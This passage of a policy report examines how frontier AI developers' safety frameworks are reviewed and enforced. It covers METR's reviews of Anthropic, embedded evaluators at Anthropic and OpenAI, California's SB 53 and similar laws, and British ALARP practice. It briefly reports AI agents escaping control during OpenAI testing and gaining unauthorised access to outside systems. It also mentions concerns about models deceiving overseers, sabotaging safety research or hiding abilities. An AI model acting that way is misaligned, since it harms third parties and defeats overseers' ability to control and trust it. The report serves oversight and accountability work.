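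METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had had only the evidence Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed.

#### Did the reviews change anything?

METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by stating that one employee had not answered and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. These changes would make the report more accurate but would not strengthen its evidence.

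In its later assessments, Anthropic relied more on the measured pace of progress, which is close to what METR had recommended. The review may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic had already included a doubling of the pace in its threshold in February, before the review began.

The timing limited what the review could achieve. METR (2026) published it on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic had given its partners Mythos Preview, a stronger model to which METR's conclusions did not apply. Anthropic also had a general veto over publication during this trial period, although it made no redactions.

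A reviewer who starts from the argument in a company's own document may also overlook a danger that the company left out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead wrote its own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to internal models and private information.

#### A dispute about the threshold for AI research

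The most important disagreement came in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review still agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews, data on training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the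 acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

Anthropic's threshold requires, among other things, that progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the pace without AI. If the earlier pace counts as 1 and the current pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2.

| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Ratio | Doubled? |
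|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Yes |

The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace. If AI was already helping, progress without it would have been slower and the ratios would be higher. METR's estimates are therefore consistent with either answer.

In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, later thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. If she is right, Anthropic has a model that counts as highly capable under its policy, and it must have any heavily redacted Risk Report externally reviewed.

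The public cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR considers ambiguous.

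Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers speed up. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

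His explanation is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research is dangerous for much the same reason that the research is. Keeping the evidence private also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. A government agency or a second evaluator could check the evidence without publishing it.

### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement on 12 September 2026. Each developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the developer follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

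Evaluators responded with their own conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September signed by more than 100 people. The signatories asked for full editorial control and openness about methods and access. They also asked companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. They said an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company, and its payment should not depend on what it finds.

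The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Accenture did not clearly meet the condition on business ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation.

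METR's arrangement is stronger. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

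Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the May review. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

#### OpenAI's first assessments

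OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations that take part have different tasks:

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| **METR** | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
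| **Transluce** | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| **Goodfire** | Analyse models internally during training and help to correct faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

An outside evaluator's ability to report its findings can depend on the details of its agreement with the developer. Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees, but they cannot publish what they learn unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work an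 essential part of the agreement.

Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because staff can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

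Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI started voluntarily. But he concludes that the terms do not amount to employee-level access, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

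The assessments focus on training and internal use, so none of the four organisations has to check, before OpenAI releases a model, whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable.

#### Can evaluators be independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The essay also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

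METR's November reviews are evidence that these ties do not make it lenient, since it published an unwelcome finding about a company preparing to sell shares. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic chose METR, decides what to redact and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Staffing is a practical problem too. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had a total of six days on site at OpenAI, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

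### Could an outsider have predicted the decision?

Researchers could test whether a framework limits a developer's judgement by giving informed outsiders the framework and the published test results, but not the decision, and asking what the developer should have done under its own rules. If the outsiders agree with one another and with the developer, the framework largely determined the decision; otherwise, the decision depended on something the framework does not contain.

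Nobody appears to have run this test formally. Applying it to past decisions is imperfect, because anyone who tries it now already knows the answers, but it still separates the cases:

| Decision | What the framework and results suggested | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: did it significantly help amateurs make weapons? | Treat as crossed, since Anthropic could not rule it out | Treated it as crossed |
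| Claude Opus 4.6: could it replace a junior researcher? | Unclear, as the policy set no standard for subjective evidence | Found that it had not crossed |
| Claude Mythos Preview: release to everyone? | Release permitted | Withheld it |
| Claude Mythos 5: could it replace leading weapons specialists? | Either answer defensible | Found that it had not crossed |
| GPT-6 Astra: release at the Critical level? | Wait for sufficient safeguards, with no stated measure of "sufficient" | Waited about four weeks |
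| GPT-6.1 Astra: release to everyone? | Unclear | Shelved it |

Opus 4 is the only case that clearly passes the test. For GPT-6 Astra, an outsider could have predicted a delay but not when it would end. For Opus 4.6, METR's review comes close to trying the test in practice. Experienced reviewers read Anthropic's case and would probably have rejected its conclusion if they had had no other information.

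A high success rate in predicting holds can also be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 of the 17 major models counted earlier without a hold, so someone who had never read a framework and always guessed "no hold" would have been right about 82% of the time. Someone who had read the frameworks could also have predicted the hold on GPT-6 Astra, which would have raised the score by one model, to 15 out of 17, or about 88%.

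Predictability is different from safety. Anyone who knew the test result could predict the outcome of xAI's rule on restricted questions, even if the limit were far too lax. Withholding Mythos Preview was probably a good decision, although nobody could have derived it from Anthropic's policy. The predictability test measures whether outsiders can hold a company to its rules, so a company with poor rules can pass.

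Embedded evaluators could run the test properly by seeing the results before a launch, writing down what they think the framework requires, and publishing their answer together with the company's decision. The November dispute suggests they might still not reach a firm answer. METR had access to Anthropic's private evidence as well as its policy, and could still conclude only that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. More access would not have removed that doubt, because part of it comes from a threshold that depends on how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

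## Can the law hold a developer to its own framework?

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework can also be breaking the law in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The act does not set an acceptable level of risk, so this duty is only as strict as the framework the developer writes. The European Union, New York and Illinois have also made rules for these companies, but those rules leave most of the judgement about acceptable risk to the developer too.

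### What SB 53 requires

Most of SB 53's duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under section 22757.12 of the law, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

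The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds, and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not define "adequacy". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

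Under SB 53, dangerous information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already find it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot make the marginal-risk argument that its model's weapons advice falls outside the law because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. It can still take the rival's chatbot into account when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the law leaves that test to the company.

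Some of the other duties are firmer. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. In 2025, Google and xAI each released a model weeks before its safety report. Doing that now with a covered model would probably break the law. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

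Only California's Attorney General can sue for a violation. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties ($1 million ÷ $500 million), and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million in response to the bill's opponents. According to the committee's analysis of an earlier draft, the bill had also required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own protocols. Legislators dropped that requirement too.

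Without audits, the Attorney General has to hear about a violation from someone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, predicted that enforcement would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Employees who work on these risks are the people most likely to know of a violation, and SB 53 protects them if they report one to the authorities, but it does not protect contractors.

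### Why vague promises are legally safer

Suppose two companies publish frameworks for the same danger. Company A promises not to release a model unless its classifiers block at least 95% of the attempts in a named biology test. Company B promises "appropriate safeguards" that reduce the risk to "an acceptable level". Each company runs the test, finds that its classifiers block 93%, and releases its model.

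Company A has violated its framework, and the Attorney General can prove it with the test result alone. Company B has probably complied. To win a case against Company B, the Attorney General would have to show that nobody there really judged the risk acceptable, or that the company skipped a step it had promised to take. Company B might be just as safe from a lawsuit if its classifiers blocked only 60%. A lawyer advising Company A would have good reason to recommend Company B's wording.

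Companies still have reasons not to make their frameworks too vague. The law penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework too vague to describe any approach to the ten subjects could be a violation. A company may also want to make firm promises, for example to reassure customers and recruits. But a framework can describe an approach to each subject without promising anything measurable, and the legal risk grows as its promises become more specific.

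Company A could also change its promise. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. If Company A lowered its limit to 90% on 1 March and released the model on 2 March, it would have until 31 March to publish the new text. The Attorney General might argue that the published version still applied on the day of the release, but the law does not clearly require a developer to publish a change before acting on it. Anthropic's voluntary policy of 2023 did require this of the company.

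Procedural promises are easier to enforce than judgements about acceptable risk. If a framework requires a written justification for each release and the company has not written one, a court does not have to decide what "acceptable" means. Likewise, a company that privately considered a risk too high but publicly called it acceptable would break the rule against misleading statements, even if its framework contained no numbers.

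### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act places binding obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies choose whether to sign the Code.

The Code deals with acceptable risk more directly than SB 53 does. Signatories must set criteria for accepting each systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from these models. They must leave a safety margin, and may not proceed if the criteria are unmet. For example, if a company believed that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on a hacking test, and that the test may understate a model's ability by up to 10 points, it would leave a 10-point margin and set its limit at 70.

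Under this system, a signatory has to say in advance what would stop it, which SB 53 doesn't clearly require. But the company still proposes both the 80 and the 10. A regulator that thinks 80 is too high has to win the scientific argument before it can show that the company did anything wrong.

METR has published model text for companies that need such a framework. The November 2025 version draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53. METR (2025) warned that the text might not fully comply with either, and said it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could therefore adapt the template until it satisfied regulators and still have a framework that METR considered too weak.

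New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and is closer to California's SB 53, which also has no such ban. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a similar one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

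"Unreasonable" is no more precise than "acceptable", but the two words differ in who interprets them. Under the earlier bills, a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company sincerely disagreed, perhaps by comparing its precautions with those of other developers. When a law enforces the company's own framework, the court starts from the company's standard.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped from SB 53. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company skipped a test or ignored its own threshold. But an auditor, like a court, cannot easily find that a company broke a loosely worded promise.

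| Rules | Who sets the level of acceptable risk | What happens if a model does not meet it | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | The developer | Whatever the developer's framework requires | Not required |
| **EU Code of Practice** (voluntary, under a binding Act) | The signatory, with a safety margin | The signatory may not proceed | Separate outside evaluation in some cases |
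| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | The developer | No general bar on unreasonable risk | Not a central part of the law |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (audits from 2028) | Mainly the developer | Depends mainly on the developer's framework | Required every year |

### Which document is binding?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI has not named its better-known *Preparedness Framework* for either purpose.

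| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Role** | OpenAI's own policy | Named as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| **Scale of harm** | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| **Test for release** | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels" |
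| **Model that can break into hardened systems by itself** | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3, with no specific safeguards or halt attached |

The legal document covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, but contains weaker commitments about them. It sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, and its highest tier for cyberattacks closely resembles that framework's Critical level, but it does not specify which tier would be unacceptable or which safeguards each tier needs. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory".

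OpenAI's framework contains some promises that a court could enforce. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. It also promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. Releasing a covered model without this document would violate the framework, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the document existed but its reasoning was poor.

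SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The natural reading is that this binds OpenAI directly to the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not to the *Preparedness Framework*. The Attorney General could dispute this, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details on governance. The *Preparedness Framework* also matters under the rule against misleading statements. If OpenAI told the public that it halts development at the Critical level and secretly continued, it could be liable for the false statement, whichever document contained it.

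Anthropic also has an SB 53 framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, it removed the policy's promise to pause. The law would probably not have prevented this even if the promise had been in the SB 53 framework, because a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification in time.

A company may have an innocent reason for keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal document, since it would be less willing to set ambitious goals if missing one could lead to a lawsuit. But the public debate and most scorecards and analyses concern the voluntary policies. Readers could easily assume that SB 53 has made those promises enforceable when the company has put different ones in its legal document.

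### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the company's first launch at the High level for cyberattack ability. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

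OpenAI had put safeguards in place against users who want to attack someone. Its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers lists training to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project's complaint was instead about the danger that the model itself might deceive its overseers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The *Preparedness Framework* has separate safeguards for that danger, and the group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity made them compulsory.

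OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and so did not require the safeguards. It based this on indirect tests and internal experts' opinions, including those of its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

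Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since the company's previous, weaker model had already led the field in completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before release.

#### Who had the better argument?

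A model that can hack but cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities to cause harm unnoticed, so OpenAI's reading, which requires both abilities, makes some sense. But it made a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the framework had not defined well enough to test. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy as a research category, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and evaluations. Unlike cybersecurity, it had no High threshold.

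OpenAI also handled two similar gaps in its evidence differently. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence on autonomy, but there it treated the model as falling short of the threshold. The precautionary cybersecurity rating activated safeguards that OpenAI had ready, while the same precaution about autonomy would have activated safeguards that it was accused of lacking.

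If the case had gone to court, the outcome might have depended largely on whether OpenAI's statement in the safety report was a clarification or an amendment. A clarification would mean that OpenAI had complied all along, while an amendment would mean that the old clause had required the safeguards and that OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification. OpenAI's good faith would not necessarily have settled the matter, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a company's statements about its compliance, not a failure to comply.

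The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over the release appears to have followed by early December. The dispute therefore produced no ruling on who gets to interpret an unclear framework, and in practice OpenAI's interpretation prevailed.

A similar case would now be harder to bring. The dispute was over a clause in the *Preparedness Framework* requiring special safeguards against misbehaviour once a model is High in cybersecurity. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published less than four months later, has no equivalent clause and instead commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations". OpenAI may not have had this dispute in mind when it wrote the new document, but the change is what one would expect if vague wording lowers legal risk.

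In July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that a model involved in the Hugging Face incident appeared to have reached the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical level for cyberattacks, which would have triggered the halt on development. Again, outsiders could read the rule but lacked the test results to show that it applied.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that its agents gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los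 Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

News reports of the suit do not mention a claim that OpenAI violated its SB 53 framework, possibly because the framework mainly covers externally deployed models and the incident happened in a test. The incident may also fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if that materially increases catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

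The older laws let the state avoid the problem of vague frameworks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state asks the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. The court may have to do this to decide the nuisance claim. If so, a judge would be deciding whether the risk was acceptable, using a standard that OpenAI did not write.

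The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 cases each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure. OpenAI faces a larger threat from the state's other demands, which are that it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and that a judge order changes to how it works.

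In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's efforts to investigate the incident openly. That openness may have helped the state, since the figure of more than 80 cases came from OpenAI's own reports. If companies conclude that openness leads to lawsuits, they may search less thoroughly for incidents or describe them more cautiously. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

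### Should the government set the safeguards?

Some people who helped shape SB 53 see it as a first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work, while rules written too late may leave society unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

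The authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 follows and has since joined Anthropic. They treat how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California still has to make. By requiring more detail, the state could reduce the advantage of vague wording without setting any safeguards itself. They also want California to build its capacity for evaluations and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

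So far, the law does little to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. In September 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a register of AI auditors, standards for their independence and a voluntary state credential. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. Developers may also pay the auditors who assess them, a conflict of interest that one of the laws' sponsors has acknowledged.

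Governor Newsom then asked experts how to strengthen the state's laws, and published their recommendations on 18 November. The recommendations would remove much of the companies' discretion. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all developers, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could also cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

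A separate proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would require government to set hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Under such a system, OpenAI could not have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by explaining what it had meant, because the government would have written the clause. The harder question of whether a model has reached a level would remain. Anthropic had difficulty deciding whether Claude Mythos 5 could replace a leading weapons specialist, and a government using the same tests would have had the same ambiguous results, though it would not have had a commercial interest in the decision.

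In June, Anthropic proposed a version of this idea in which the government could block or discourage releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Outside evaluators would state publicly whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

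#### The case against fixed legal standards

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He objected that the bill applied to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that rested on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument, since the company found within a few years that some of its early tests and safeguards no longer fitted its models. A legislature would probably have been slower to correct them.

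The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the main requirements of one proposal for governing frontier AI, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. There is also no certified group of assessors to carry them out. If a law requires such audits too early, companies may buy weak ones that satisfy it. Regulators could also set a standard too low, and a developer that met it could claim official approval for a dangerous release.

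These are strong reasons to keep technical details out of a statute, but weaker reasons to let each company decide how much risk the public should bear. A legislature could set the result that safeguards must achieve and let an agency update the tests, or it could leave the tests to developers and require an outside body to approve them. SB 53 gives no agency such a role. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

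Moving the decision to government does not guarantee accountability either, because officials who apply an unpublished test are as hard to check as a company that calls its own risk acceptable. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has kept secret the framework for the voluntary reviews introduced by President Trump's June executive order. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even confirm that a review took place. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the need for reviews but distinguishes a governance process, with published thresholds and deadlines, from a "reservation of discretion". She points out that export controls on computing hardware have long used public thresholds while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

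California's recommendations are not yet law. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them, and that the legislature was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks Congress is unlikely to override it soon and sees a court challenge as the bigger risk.

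## How do other industries make judgements about acceptable risk accountable?

In the nuclear, offshore oil and aviation industries, the operator usually makes the first judgement about how much risk of disaster is acceptable, as an AI developer does, but then has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse approval. British safety law and American nuclear regulation suggest that operators can use discretion and still be held accountable. The Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX cases show that these arrangements can fail when the reviewer does not examine the judgement properly.

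### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a safe speed. Legislators decide in advance what a rule requires, while courts decide afterwards, case by case, what a standard requires.

A rule takes effort to write but little to apply, because the driver can read the sign and the police officer can read the speedometer. It will also be wrong in some cases, since a limit of 30 is too high on ice and needlessly low on an empty road. A standard can account for both, but the driver has to guess what a court would think, and the court has to hear evidence every time. Writing a rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation recurs often.

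Standards suit fast-changing technology better than rules do, because a rule may be out of date before it has been used much. This applies to frontier AI, which has a few major releases a year, each a new kind of model. But the effect of a standard depends heavily on who applies it, since drivers who judged the safety of their own speed, for example, would rarely find it unsafe.

Regulators can also set a required result and let companies choose how to achieve it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a limit on risk does not lock in today's safety measures and gives companies a reason to invent better ones. But the regulator needs a lot of expertise to check whether a company has met the limit.

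Many industries mix these approaches. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a defence of safety cases, notes that Lord Cullen recommended both fixed rules and broader goals after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. By itself the phrase is as vague as "acceptable", but regulators have put numbers around it. Koessler and colleagues give the limits that the UK nuclear regulator uses for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public:

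| Risk of death per plant per year | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Between the two limits | The operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

In the middle region, the operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year, which is 0.02 expected deaths a year in total. A new valve would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing 0.2 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000.

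If a valve's safety benefit is valued at £400,000, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would reject the valve at a cost of £600,000. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the operator would probably have to install it anyway, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. The operator could refuse a valve that cost £40 million.

Someone still has to judge what counts as "gross", but the operator's judgement is not final. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes the instructions its inspectors follow, including *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025), which covers both assessing safety cases and enforcing the law. An offshore oil operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. If HSE prosecutes, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably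 have done more. In California, by contrast, the Attorney General would have to prove that an AI developer broke its own framework.

The numbers came out of a public dispute over the proposed Sizewell B nuclear plant. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the plant, found that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. In 1986 he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE later extended the approach to other industries, and received more than 150 responses when it consulted on the change, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

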